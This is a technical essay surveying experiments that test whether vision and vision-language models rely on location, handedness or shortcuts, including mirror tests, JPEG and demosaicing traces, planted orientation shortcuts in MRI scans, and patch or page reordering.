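A mirrored photograph of a jaguar still shows a jaguar, but not one that exists, because the spots on a jaguar's left flank differ from those on its right. In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on recognising individual jaguars. Each model turns a photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for photographs of the same animal. They cut the jaguars out of their backgrounds and compared the embeddings of each cut-out and its mirror image. The average similarity, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction, was 0.997 for EVA-02, a general-purpose vision transformer, and 0.746 for MiewID-MSv3, a model trained on wildlife.

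Rueda-Toicen and colleagues link high similarity to training on mirrored copies. In a controlled experiment, training on them didn't help a model match an animal's opposite flanks and made it worse at matching photographs of the same flank. A similarity near 1 is hard to interpret on its own because embeddings of different jaguars may also be close together. The researchers therefore checked whether a mirrored cut-out was closer to some other jaguar than to its own original.

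They also measured reliance on the background by dividing each model's retrieval score on backgrounds alone by its score on jaguars alone. Across 15 networks, the rank correlation between this ratio and mirror similarity was 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.77. I-JEPA had a ratio of 1.17, meaning it did better with the background than with the jaguar, and EVA-02 had a ratio of 0.66, yet both had a mirror similarity above 0.96. A model's response to mirroring is therefore a poor guide to how much it uses the background.

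Mirroring a picture can also change the correct answer to a question about it. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine vision-language models on two question sets with the pictures mirrored. Average accuracy fell by 6.9 points on MMBench, which depends heavily on the pictures, and by 3.6 on MMMU-Pro, which depends more on reasoning. But they marked the answers against the key for the original pictures. If a question asks which side of the plate the cup is on, a model that answers correctly for the mirrored picture is marked wrong. To measure robustness, a researcher has to remove such questions or correct the key.

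### Separating location from handedness

If mirroring lowers accuracy, the cause could be either the new location or the new handedness. A two-by-two design can separate them. The one below is an illustration, not an established protocol.

Suppose a researcher cuts a picture down the middle into halves L and R, with mirror images L\* and R\*. Suppose also that L contains a watermark shaped like the letter F, and the researcher suspects that the classifier uses it.

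| Version | Halves, left to right | Side with the F | The F reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | L, R | Left | Forwards |
| Halves swapped | R, L | Right | Forwards |
| Each half mirrored in place | L\*, R\* | Left | Backwards |
| Whole image mirrored | R\*, L\* | Right | Backwards |

A classifier that looks for any bright mark on the left should fail on the second and fourth versions. One that looks for the shape of an F, wherever it is, should fail on the third and fourth. Both should fail on the fourth version, which mirrors the whole image, so the researcher can't use it to tell them apart.

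The second and third versions have a seam down the middle, where two edges that were not next to each other in the original image now meet. An object that straddled the middle is now split between opposite sides of the frame. If accuracy drops on either version, the seam may be the cause.

The other two versions have no seam, which makes it possible to correct for it. Let A with a subscript O, S, M or W be the accuracy on the original, swapped, mirrored-in-place and wholly mirrored pictures. If the costs of a new location, a new handedness and a seam simply add up, then

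location cost = (A_O + A_M − A_S − A_W)/2

handedness cost = (A_O + A_S − A_M − A_W)/2

seam cost = (A_O + A_W − A_S − A_M)/2

Suppose the four accuracies are 90%, 70%, 82% and 78%. Changing location then lowers accuracy by 12 points, the seam lowers it by 8, and changing handedness has no effect. Comparing only the original and swapped versions would have attributed all 20 points to location, including the 8 caused by the seam.

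The correction fails if location and handedness matter only in combination. For example, a classifier might rely on whether an animal faces the nearer side of the frame or the middle. Mirroring the whole image preserves this relation, while swapping the halves or mirroring each in place reverses it. The formulas would then assign the whole loss to the seam. Painting a grey strip down the middle of all four versions would give them the same visible edge, but it wouldn't repair objects that the cut divides. Pictures with the object in the middle of one half are safer, because the object stays whole and keeps its distance from the frame's nearest side edge in every version.

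In a transformer, a researcher can avoid the seam in the pixels by changing the position codes instead. Cui and colleagues mirrored the codes and left the picture alone. In another test, they mirrored the picture and then mirrored the codes back, so that each patch's content was reversed but its coded position was not. Three models then moved away from the answer they had given for the mirrored picture on 76–91% of left-right questions. Their answers therefore depended more on the position codes than on whether the content of each patch was mirrored.

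Cui and colleagues measured how much rearranging the codes disrupts a model's answers, using questions the model had answered correctly for both a picture and its mirror image. Rearrangements that kept the two objects in the same left-right order still changed 19–50% of the answers. Those that reversed the order changed 60–74%, and the mirror arrangement changed 84–96%.

### Can a network tell that a photograph is mirrored?

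Mirroring causes a distribution shift only if mirrored photographs differ from ordinary ones as a group. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured this difference by training networks to tell the two apart. An object, such as a hand or a screw, is chiral if no rotation can make it match its mirror image. A collection of pictures is visually chiral if some pictures are more likely than their mirror images. A collection of hand photographs need not be visually chiral, since left and right hands are about equally common.

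They took 700,000 Instagram photographs of people, mirrored each one, and trained a ResNet-50 to tell the originals from the mirrored copies. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on new Instagram photographs and on more varied photographs from Flickr. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Input | Instagram | Flickr |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures, shrunk | 92 | 57 |
| Random crops | 80 | 59 |
| Random crops, trained on pictures without text | 74 | 55 |

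The researchers found the cues by computing heat maps of the areas that contributed most to the correct answer and grouping similar areas together. Text was the strongest cue. Without it, the groups included watches, which people usually wear on the left wrist, and shirt collars, which usually button on a consistent side. Other groups showed shirt pockets, guitars, and phones held up to take a picture in a mirror.

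Faces also contain cues to whether a photo has been mirrored. A network trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits, was 81% accurate on new portraits from the same set and 60% on a different set. Lin and colleagues checked some of the FFHQ portraits by hand and found that about twice as many people parted their hair from left to right as the other way. They offer this only as a possible explanation and couldn't explain every group of faces.

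These tests train a new classifier, so they show that handedness can be detected, not that an object classifier uses it. But a classifier trained only on unmirrored photographs could lose accuracy on mirrored text or collars because they differ from its training data, even if it doesn't rely on any particular location in the image.

### Traces of the sensor and the file format

Some of the 92% accuracy came from how cameras process pictures. With whole pictures, the heat maps often highlighted the corners and edges, where there was little to see. Lin and colleagues traced this to two processing steps that most digital photographs go through.

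The first is Bayer demosaicing. Each point on a typical camera sensor measures only one colour, through a grid of filters that repeats every two pixels. One row alternates green and red, and the next alternates blue and green. Software then estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours. A row of four filters runs green, red, green, red, so its mirror image starts with red instead of green. A row of five starts and ends with green, so mirroring leaves it unchanged. Demosaicing can therefore reveal a reversal when the image's width is even, but not when it is odd.

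The second step is JPEG compression, which divides the picture into blocks, starting from the top left. Each block covers a width of 8 pixels for brightness and usually 16 for colour. If the width of an original picture isn't a multiple of 16, the blocks at its right edge are incomplete, and mirroring moves them to the left.

Both cases follow from one rule. Let T be mirroring and J the processing step. If it makes no difference which comes first, so that

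J(T(x)) = T(J(x))

for every picture x, then processing can't add a sign of mirroring to a collection that had none. Lin and colleagues tested the rule on pictures of random noise, which have no text or collars to give the answer away. They processed the pictures, mirrored half of them, and trained a network to tell which. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces the results from the notes to their code. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

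| Processing | 99 pixels wide | 100 pixels wide | 112 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demosaicing | 50 | 99 | 99 |
| JPEG | 99 | 99 | 50 |
| Both | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The network did no better than chance when the pictures had gone through demosaicing alone and their width was odd, or when they had gone through JPEG compression alone and their width was a multiple of 16. No width is both odd and a multiple of 16, so demosaicing and JPEG compression together always left a trace.

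Random cropping hides where the picture began, but it is not a complete remedy. One test used 512-pixel crops taken at random from the central 544 pixels of 576-pixel noise pictures, which kept the crops away from the borders. Accuracy was 50% with demosaicing alone, 50% with JPEG alone, and 99% with both.

With demosaicing alone, a crop's top row can start with green or red, depending on where the crop begins. A mirrored crop that starts with red has the same filter pattern as an unmirrored crop taken one pixel further along, so the pattern no longer shows whether the crop was mirrored. With JPEG alone, the block boundaries no longer show this either, because random cropping already puts them everywhere mirroring could move them.

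With both steps, the network can use the position of the filter pattern relative to the JPEG block grid. In an unmirrored picture from this experiment, the first column of every JPEG block has green and blue filters, and the last has green and red. After mirroring, the first column has green and red. Cropping shifts both patterns together, so their relative position stays the same. Mirroring changes it because the filter pattern is symmetric only about the middle of a pixel column and the block grid only about lines between columns, so no line is an axis of symmetry for both.

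Random cropping therefore removes the signal if the pictures went through only one of the two processing steps and the crops avoid the borders, but real cameras commonly apply both steps. On the Instagram photographs, cropping shifted the heat maps from the corners towards things like collars, and accuracy fell from 92% to 80%. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from processing, because a few groups of highlighted areas consisted of sharp edges with no obvious meaning.

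These traces could become a shortcut if a developer mirrors only some of the classes. For example, if the developer mirrors all the truck pictures so that the trucks face the same way as the cars, a network could recognise trucks from the order of the colour filters within each block, anywhere in the frame. Mirroring every training picture with the same probability, whatever its class, prevents this.

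### Turning the picture upside down

A vertical flip swaps top and bottom. It is equivalent to a half turn followed by a mirror reversal, so it changes handedness as well. It does far more damage than mirroring alone. Maheshwari measured these losses on ImageNet, in percentage points:

| Network | Vertical flip | Quarter turn clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.56 | 26.42 |
| ResNet-152 | 24.22 | 24.92 |
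| ViT-B/16 | 29.62 | 30.04 |
| ViT-L/16 | 27.39 | 26.56 |

Mirroring barely hurt these networks, so handedness can't explain much of the loss from the vertical flip. But that flip also breaks regularities that hold wherever an object is in the frame, so the loss doesn't show that the networks rely on a spatial shortcut. Gravity makes cups stand with their openings up and lamps hang down from their cords. Light mostly comes from above, so the flip puts the shading on the wrong side of objects. People also photograph most things the right way up. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) partly attribute the weakness of models such as CLIP on rotated pictures to this "photographer's bias" in the training data.

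An unfamiliar pose can cause errors even without a background. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 3D models of 51 objects on their own, upright and in random rotations, and offered two labels for each picture. Four of the five vision networks got every upright object right, and the fifth missed one. On the rotated objects, the best network scored 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%, while people with unlimited time scored 98.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because the researchers chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because they had fooled another network. On the rest, the best network scored 82%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, scored 97.7% on all the rotated pictures, almost as high as people.

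### Orientation as a shortcut in breast scans

Models can also recognise which way up a picture is. In *RotBench* (2025), GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all identified upside-down pictures more than 70% of the time. If orientation is related to the label in the training data, a classifier can use it as a shortcut.

*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) planted a link between orientation and label in real magnetic resonance scans of breast cancer patients. The task was to decide whether a slice of the scan contained a tumour. In the training and validation sets, every slice with a tumour faced up and every slice without one faced down. The test set came from 150 other patients and didn't have this link. A ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 both reached 100% accuracy on the validation set and 52% on the test set. A ResNet-50 trained on 600 patients without a planted shortcut scored 82% on the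 test set, so the task itself was learnable.

The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with different patients. Each time, validation accuracy reached about 100% within the first few passes through the training data, while test accuracy stayed at about 50%. When they planted a link between the label and ethnicity, menopause or type of surgery instead, test accuracy was still about 70% or higher. Only linking the label to the strength of the scanner's magnetic field was as harmful as linking it to orientation.

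According to Won and colleagues, the networks labelled slices that faced up as tumours and slices that faced down as healthy. For ResNet-50, they list a positive predictive value of 0.04 and a negative predictive value of 1.00. Taken literally, these values would mean that about 2% of the test slices contain a tumour, but the figures for the magnetic-field experiment would imply about 60% for the same test set. The values make sense as recall, with the network finding 4% of the tumours and recognising all of the healthy slices. It therefore called almost every test slice healthy, probably because almost all of them faced down.

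Flipping the test slices vertically would directly check whether the network relies on orientation. If it does, it should classify nearly all of them as tumours, whether or not they contain one. If the flip only made the slices harder to classify, the network would be less likely to assign nearly all of them to the class that faced up in training. Adding vertically flipped copies of every training slice, with the label unchanged, would break the relation between orientation and diagnosis. Developers usually add left-right flipped copies, which would preserve that relation.

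## Reversing or shuffling the order of patches and pages

A transformer usually receives the patches of a picture row by row, starting from the top left. Reversing the order feeds it the patches, or the pages of a document, from last to first. Writing within each patch still runs forwards, unlike in a mirrored picture. The effect depends on which tokens can exchange information and on whether the position signals move with the patches.

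### Causal and bidirectional reading

In a bidirectional model, such as a standard vision transformer, every token takes in information from every other token. Most models that generate text are causal, meaning that each token takes in information only from itself and the tokens before it.

Suppose a causal model receives three patches in the order A, B, C. The token for A contains information about A alone, while the token for C draws on all three patches. If a researcher reverses the order, the token for C contains information about C alone, and the token for A draws on all three. In both cases, the model can use every patch to compute an answer at the end of the sequence, but it computes that answer from different intermediate results.

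Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models*, give the rule for bidirectional self-attention. Let X be a matrix with one row per patch, and let P be a matrix that puts the rows in a different order. Then

Attn(PX) = P Attn(X)

The outputs are in the new order but are otherwise the same. If the classification token keeps its place, its final state doesn't change either, so the model gives the same answer.

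Order therefore affects a bidirectional model only through its position signals. If every patch keeps its original position embedding, reversing the order has no effect. If the embeddings stay with the slots in the sequence, the top left patch gets the embedding for the bottom right, and the model receives an image whose layout is rotated by 180 degrees while each patch stays upright. A report of an order reversal is hard to interpret unless it says which method the researchers used.

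Patch order matters more in models that save computation by limiting attention. Kutscher and colleagues trained four kinds of network from scratch with six patch orders, including row by row, column by column and a spiral. A vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet was about 37.5% with every order. The accuracy of Transformer-XL, which processes a sequence in segments and keeps a memory of earlier ones, rose 1.92 points with the column-by-column order and fell 6.43 points with the spiral. Longformer, in which most tokens attend only to a window of nearby tokens, improved by up to 1.83 points with other orders. In a 14 by 14 grid read row by row, a patch's right-hand neighbour is one place away in the sequence and the patch below it is 14 places away, so the order determines which patches share a window.

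The fourth network was a version of Mamba, which updates a running state h as it reads each patch x:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

If A is always 0.5 and B is always 1, the inputs 1, 0, 0 give a final state of 0.25, and the inputs 0, 0, 1 give a final state of 1. The version that Kutscher and colleagues used scans the picture in four directions and adds up the results. It did worse with every order that wasn't row by row or column by column, probably because the other orders conflict with the four directions it scans in.

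In these matched tests, each network was trained and tested with the same order, so the results show how easily a design learns from an order, not which patches it relies on. The networks were weak by ImageNet standards, and well-trained ones may respond differently.

The six orders did not include a reversal of the usual one, which would probably have mattered less. Reversing the sequence preserves the distance between any two patches, so Longformer's windows would contain the same neighbours. In the Mamba version, it would only swap each scan with the one in the opposite direction.

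Kutscher and colleagues also let a network learn its own patch order. Their method gives each patch location a score, samples orders in which high-scoring locations tend to come early, and adjusts the scores to favour orders that reduce classification errors. Compared with the usual order, this raised accuracy by up to 3.01 percentage points on ImageNet and 13.35 on a set of satellite images.

### Reversing the second copy of a picture

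In a vision-language model, whether the picture or the question comes first can matter more than the order of the patches. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which is causal, and Gemma-3-27B, which is causal except that patches within a picture can exchange information in both directions.

When Qwen3-VL received a photograph before the question, the internal states of the patches were identical whether the question was about a television or a cat, because they couldn't depend on text that came after them. When the question came first, the similarity between the states for the two questions fell from 1 to 0.825 by the last layer.

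Even so, Qwen3-VL did worse with the question first. On NaturalBench, a test with 1,900 groups of four picture-question pairs, its group accuracy (the share of groups with all four pairs right) was 0.270 with the question first and 0.351 with the question last. With the question first, hundreds of patch tokens separate it from the answer, and Abhinandan and colleagues found that the model then makes little use of it. Gemma-3 didn't show this gap. It was the largest of their five models and the only one with bidirectional attention within pictures, so they can't say which of these explains the difference.

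Showing the picture and question twice raised accuracy. Every patch in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, even in a causal model. Abhinandan and colleagues then reversed the patch order of the second copy. They expected a small gain for Qwen3-VL, because its neighbouring patches would appear in a new order, and none for Gemma-3. On Winoground, a test with 400 groups, Qwen3-VL's group accuracy rose from 0.403 to 0.410 and Gemma-3's fell from 0.318 to 0.298.

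They take this as confirmation, but the changes amount to about three more correct groups for Qwen3-VL and eight fewer for Gemma-3. The standard error of each score is more than 0.02. On NaturalBench, which has nearly five times as many groups, the reversal left Qwen3-VL's accuracy at 0.374. For both models, a random patch order did about as well as the forward and reversed orders. The reversal also changed the position indices, which can affect a bidirectional model too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reading order. It does suggest that patch order matters little once a model has received the whole picture.

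### Predicting paper acceptance from page images

Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, used order reversal to look for shortcuts in documents. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older relative of Qwen3-VL, to predict from page images whether a conference had accepted a research paper. A second model, PaperScorer-Text, used the extracted text. The main dataset contains 24,888 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. On recent papers, the vision model was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer.

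The researchers removed author names, acknowledgements, and everything from the references onwards. They also left out all papers from 2024, because the first page offered a shortcut for telling accepted papers from rejected ones. For that year, accepted papers were available only in their final versions, with the authors' names, while rejected papers were available as anonymous submissions. Blanking out the names didn't remove the difference in layout, so the introduction started at a different height, on average, in accepted papers than in rejected ones. The vision model remained unusually accurate on these papers even with the names blanked out.

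To check for other shortcuts that depend on position, Konan and colleagues reversed the order of the pages for the vision model and the order of the sections for the text model. The table gives their results with approximate standard errors, calculated from the accuracy and the number of papers.

| Input | Order in training | Order in testing | Accuracy (%) | Papers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
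| Page images | Forward | Forward | 68.4 | 2,498 | 0.9 |
| Page images | Reversed | Reversed | 67.2 | 2,498 | 0.9 |
| Page images | Forward | Reversed | 66.1 | 1,253 | 1.3 |
| Text | Forward | Forward | 67.0 | 2,495 | 0.9 |
| Text | Reversed | Reversed | 65.7 | 2,495 | 1.0 |
| Text | Forward | Reversed | 64.9 | 1,252 | 1.3 |

The matched reversal lowered the vision model's accuracy by 1.2 points. The standard error of this difference would be 1.3 points if the two sets of results were independent, but both models probably classified the same papers. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, and the drop could still be due to chance. Neither standard error includes the variation between training runs.

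The forward-trained model's score on reversed pages is harder to interpret because it comes from a different sample than its score on forward pages. Konan and colleagues describe the reversed inputs as validation papers, and their number matches the validation set (1,252 papers), not the test set (2,495). They don't give the model's accuracy on the same papers in forward order. Reversing the pages lowered accuracy by 3.9 points if the forward accuracy was 70%, but had almost no effect if it was 66%. Comparing the two samples gives a drop of 2.3 points with a standard error of 1.6.

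Konan and colleagues conclude that the models are "not merely keying on early-section or early-page cues" and that the vision model is especially insensitive to order. The table doesn't support the claim that the vision model is less sensitive than the text model. Reversing the order in both training and testing lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for page images and 1.3 for text. Models trained on the forward order scored lower on reversed inputs, by 2.3 points for page images and 2.1 for text.

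### Cues that survive a page reversal

The 2024 papers illustrate a bigger problem with the claim about early pages. Suppose Konan and colleagues had kept those papers, and a model had learned to predict acceptance from the height of the introduction on the first page. Reversing the pages would move that page to the end of the sequence but leave the introduction at the same height on it.

A matched reversal can't detect this shortcut because it trains a new model on the same pages and labels, with the pages in reverse order. The new model can learn to find the cue on the last page instead of the first, so its accuracy could stay the same even if the original first page were the only one that mattered.

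Testing the forward-trained model on reversed pages is more informative, but it can miss the shortcut too. The first page of a paper has a title and an abstract, so a model can recognise it anywhere in the sequence, much as a classifier can recognise a metal token in either corner of a mirrored X-ray. The test would therefore detect a model that relies on whichever page comes first, but not one that relies on the page with the title.

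Reversing the pages may even make the first page easier for the model to use. A typical paper takes up about 12,400 tokens, or 1,240 per page, so in forward order more than 11,000 tokens separate the first page from the end of the paper. Reversal puts the first page last, close to where the model answers. If distance weakens a page's influence, as it weakened the question's influence in Qwen3-VL, a model that relies on the first page could do better on reversed papers.

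A reversal also barely moves the middle pages of a document. In a ten-page paper, pages 5 and 6 just swap places. If a model relied on the middle positions, it would receive nearly the same pages there as before.

Reordering the pages doesn't change the paper's length, which helps to predict acceptance. Konan and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on text features such as word counts and numbers of figure references. It was right 61.1% of the time on ICLR papers. Its strongest feature was the length of the text, with about twice the weight of the next one. Papers in the dataset typically have about ten pages but can have up to 33, so a vision model could use the number of page images while ignoring their content, and it would do equally well with the pages in any order.

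There is some evidence that length isn't the only cue. Konan and colleagues trained another vision model on papers from many conferences, and it was nearly 90% accurate on papers for AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, although accepted and rejected papers there were equally long. But this accuracy is suspiciously high, because Konan and colleagues estimate that even an ideal predictor would be right only about 80% of the time on a balanced set. That rough estimate is based on an experiment at another conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. The labels may also help explain the high accuracy, because the researchers counted a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but didn't appear in its proceedings. Such papers could differ from accepted ones in ways that have little to do with reviewers' decisions.

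The forward-trained vision model beat guessing by 16 points on reversed pages and 18 points on forward ones, so most of its accuracy doesn't depend on particular pages coming first or last. The matched reversal shows that a model can learn the task about equally well with the pages in either order. Neither result shows which pages the model needs.

### Testing single pages

Konan and colleagues tiled ten pages into a single image of 2,380 by 1,512 pixels and trained a new model on these panels. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points, to 66.1%, while the share of the text that the original Qwen model could read from the images fell from about 80% to 30%. This suggests that a model can do without much of the readable text. It doesn't show which page matters, because the first page is still in the panel. The tiling experiment is the closest they came to a test that drops, crops or isolates pages.

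They also measured which sections the model attended to when it gave its decision. Discussion sections received 37% of the attention, experiments 28%, and introductions 9%. This seems to contradict the idea that the model relies on the first page, but a causal model may attend more to late sections because they are closer to the answer. Repeating the measurement on a model trained with reversed pages would test this explanation. If the discussion still received the most attention when it came near the beginning, closeness to the answer couldn't be the reason.

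An editing experiment gives more direct evidence, though only for the text model. Konan and colleagues took 30 accepted papers that the model had scored as borderline and had an AI coding agent rewrite one section at a time without changing any numerical results. The largest gains in the predicted probability of acceptance were 5.4 to 6.1 points for experiments and discussions, 4.7 for methods, and 3.9 to 4.2 for introductions and background sections. The model therefore responds to wording throughout the paper. The differences between sections are small and may depend on how much room for improvement each section had.

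Blanking out pages would be a better test of whether the vision model needs the first page. With the model's weights fixed, a researcher could blank out the first page of every paper, then each of the other pages in separate runs. Blanking a page instead of deleting it keeps the paper the same length. If accuracy fell from 68% to 60% with the first page blank, and to 67% with any one of the other pages blank, losing the first page would lower accuracy by 7 points more than losing another page.

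Swapping pages between papers avoids the blank page, which is unfamiliar to the model. The researcher could swap the first pages of an accepted and a rejected paper and see whether the predictions switch too. Each first page would no longer match the topic of the pages after it, so swapping first pages between two accepted papers would be a useful control.

A keep-only test would show the model only the first page. High accuracy would mean that this page is often enough to predict acceptance, and paper length couldn't explain the result because every input would be one page long. Low accuracy would be less informative because the model has never received a one-page paper. In that case, training a new model on first pages alone would show how well they predict acceptance.

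### Shuffling patches

Researchers cut an image into a grid of patches and rearrange them to test whether a classifier needs the arrangement of an object's parts or can recognise the object from the parts alone. Reversing the order of the patches keeps neighbours next to each other, but a random shuffle separates them.

BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, are convolutional networks that can't use the overall arrangement. Each one computes class scores from small windows of the picture and averages them:

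score for class c = (1/N) × (s_c(window 1) + … + s_c(window N))

The order of the terms doesn't affect the average, so the network's output can't depend on whether a beak was above or below a wing unless both fit in one window. *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* (Fan, Xian and colleagues, 2020) reports that networks of this kind with windows of 33 by 33 pixels reached competitive accuracy on ImageNet. An ordinary VGG16 also lost only slightly more than 10 points on scrambled pictures, measured by how often the right label was among its top five predictions.

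This shows that small patches contain enough information to classify many ImageNet pictures. Ordinary networks may still use how the patches are arranged when that information is available.

### False edges

Shuffling the patches of a picture creates false edges at the seams and splits anything that lies across a cut. Swapping two halves of a picture does the same, but a grid has many more cuts.

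A BagNet can't use the arrangement of distant parts of a picture, but shuffling can still alter nearly everything it does use. Suppose its windows are 33 pixels wide and the picture is 224 pixels wide. About 56% of the windows that lie within the picture cross a boundary between cells after a 3 by 3 shuffle, and about 97% do after a 6 by 6 shuffle. If the BagNet's accuracy fell, a researcher could wrongly conclude that it relies on the overall shape of objects.

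The same problem affects a recent comparison of people and networks. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) shuffled 800 pictures from 16 broad categories in 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 grids. They say the coarser shuffle removes global shape, such as an object's outline, and the finer one also removes local shape, such as the form of its parts. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained after each shuffle.

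| Classifier | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 |

When Burgert and colleagues smoothed away the texture instead, the ResNet50 with basic training kept 79.5% of its accuracy. They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, contrary to an influential claim by Geirhos and colleagues that these networks are biased towards texture.

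The networks clearly have trouble with small shuffled cells, but the loss of shape may not be the only reason. The 6 by 6 shuffle makes ten cuts across the picture and the 3 by 3 shuffle makes four, so the finer shuffle also adds two and a half times the length of false edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the networks. They checked that shuffling preserves texture by measuring fine detail before and after, but they scaled the results from 0 to 1, where 1 means no loss, so the measure can't show added detail such as false edges.

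The two versions of ResNet50 have the same design, but the one with modern training kept more than twice as much of its accuracy as the other after the finer shuffle. Modern training may have led it to use more of the object, or may only have made it less sensitive to hard edges. Burgert and colleagues point out that some training methods alter pictures in similar ways, for example by blanking out square blocks.

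In *Intriguing properties of vision transformers* (2021), Naseer and colleagues also shuffled patches and found that transformers tolerated this better than convolutional networks did. In the newer comparison, ViT did barely better than the ResNet50 with modern training, so the training method may explain part of the transformers' advantage.

Cutting the picture along a transformer's patch boundaries avoids putting false edges inside the tokens. A 224-pixel picture has 14 patches of 16 pixels along each side, so grids of 2 by 2, 7 by 7 and 14 by 14 fit exactly. Each patch then keeps its pixels, and only its position and neighbours change. The 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 grids don't fit, so they cut through patches and mix pixels from different places in one token.

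A convolutional network has no such boundaries. The researcher can instead draw the same thin grey grid over the original and shuffled pictures, like the grey strip in the mirror test. The grid doesn't rejoin object parts that the cuts split, so it also helps to compare several cell sizes.

### Shuffling inside the network

Some researchers leave the picture intact and shuffle the network's internal maps. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) reports that this greatly reduces classification performance in the first layer, and that the damage shrinks in later layers. In those later layers, much of the useful information is in which filters respond and how strongly, rather than where.

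Fan and colleagues compared shuffling at test time with shuffling during training. Using VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, they randomly rearranged the values within each feature map before each of the last 30% of the convolutional layers. They drew a new arrangement every time, so the network couldn't learn to undo it.

| Training | Testing | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 74.10 |
| Normal | Shuffled | 23.49 |
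| Shuffled | Shuffled | 74.07 |
| Shuffled | Normal | 73.74 |

Fan and colleagues' original network lost about 50 points when they shuffled the maps in its late layers. Some of this loss may come from unfamiliar internal states, but the network had clearly come to depend on the normal arrangement. A new network could learn to do without that arrangement, so the matched result, 74.07%, doesn't show whether the original network used location in those layers. The matched page reversal in PaperScorer has the same limitation.

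When Fan and colleagues shuffled the last 54% of the layers in both training and testing, accuracy was 71.44%. It dropped to 57.05% when they shuffled the last 77%. The early layers therefore need the arrangement more than the late ones do.

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, shuffled features inside the network rather than pieces of the picture, to avoid creating false edges. They first trained a network whose outputs each depended on only a small part of the picture, down to 11 by 11 pixels. Then they froze it and trained a second network to combine these outputs, either in their normal places or in one fixed random arrangement. The first network always received an intact picture, so its features contained no artefacts from cutting.

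On drawings, the second network improved accuracy a lot when the features were in their normal places, and less when they were scrambled. On ImageNet and a set of animal photographs, it improved accuracy less, and not at all when the features were scrambled. Scrambling the features only at test time also hurt performance much more on drawings than on animal photographs. A line drawing has no fur or feathers to help identify the animal, so the network has to rely more on how the lines fit together.

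A fixed scramble loses no information, since anyone who knows the arrangement can undo it. It still lowers a convolutional network's accuracy, because the small filters combine neighbouring features, which come from unrelated parts of the picture after scrambling. A drop in a newly trained network's accuracy can therefore mean that its design can't use information that is still there. A matched reversal avoids this problem because it keeps the same features next to each other.

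## Combining the tests when cues overlap

When a picture contains more than one cue to its label, a keep-only test and a removal test can lead to opposite conclusions about the same region, even if both work as intended. Two classifiers simple enough to work out by hand show how this happens.

### A corner that is sufficient but never decides

Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. The object in each picture supplies a cue o, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. A mark in the corner supplies a second cue, w, which matches the label 80% of the time. The two cues make their mistakes independently. The classifier computes

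score = 3o + w

and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Blanking a region sets its cue to 0, and the classifier guesses if the score is 0.

On whole pictures, w is too small to reverse the sign of the score, so the score always has the same sign as o and accuracy is 90%. With the corner blanked, the score is 3o and every answer stays the same. With only the corner left, the score is w and accuracy is 80%.

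The corner alone gives the classifier's original answer for 74% of the pictures (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), but it isn't necessary for any of them. A researcher who ran only the keep-only test might report that the classifier relies on the corner, and one who ran only the removal test might report that it ignores the corner.

The classifier does use the corner a little. Blanking it changes the score by one point every time, for example from 4 to 3, so a removal test that records raw scores would detect the change. This small influence matters when the object is hard to see. If the object is hidden in a tenth of new pictures, o is 0 in those pictures and the corner decides the answer. Accuracy is then 89%, and blanking the corner lowers it to 86%.

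### Two regions with the same cue

Suppose the same mark appears in two corners. Their cues, a and b, are always equal and match the label 90% of the time, and the classifier's score is a + b. Accuracy is 90% on whole pictures, 90% with either corner blanked, and 50% with both blanked. A researcher who blanks one region at a time would find no necessary region, although the classifier uses only the marks.

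Raw scores help here too, since blanking one corner halves the score. They wouldn't help if the classifier used only the stronger of the two marks, as a network with max pooling might. Replacing a mark can reveal more than blanking it. If the researcher puts a random mark in one corner, it contradicts the other mark in half of the pictures. In those pictures the score is 0 and the classifier has to guess, so overall accuracy falls to 70%.

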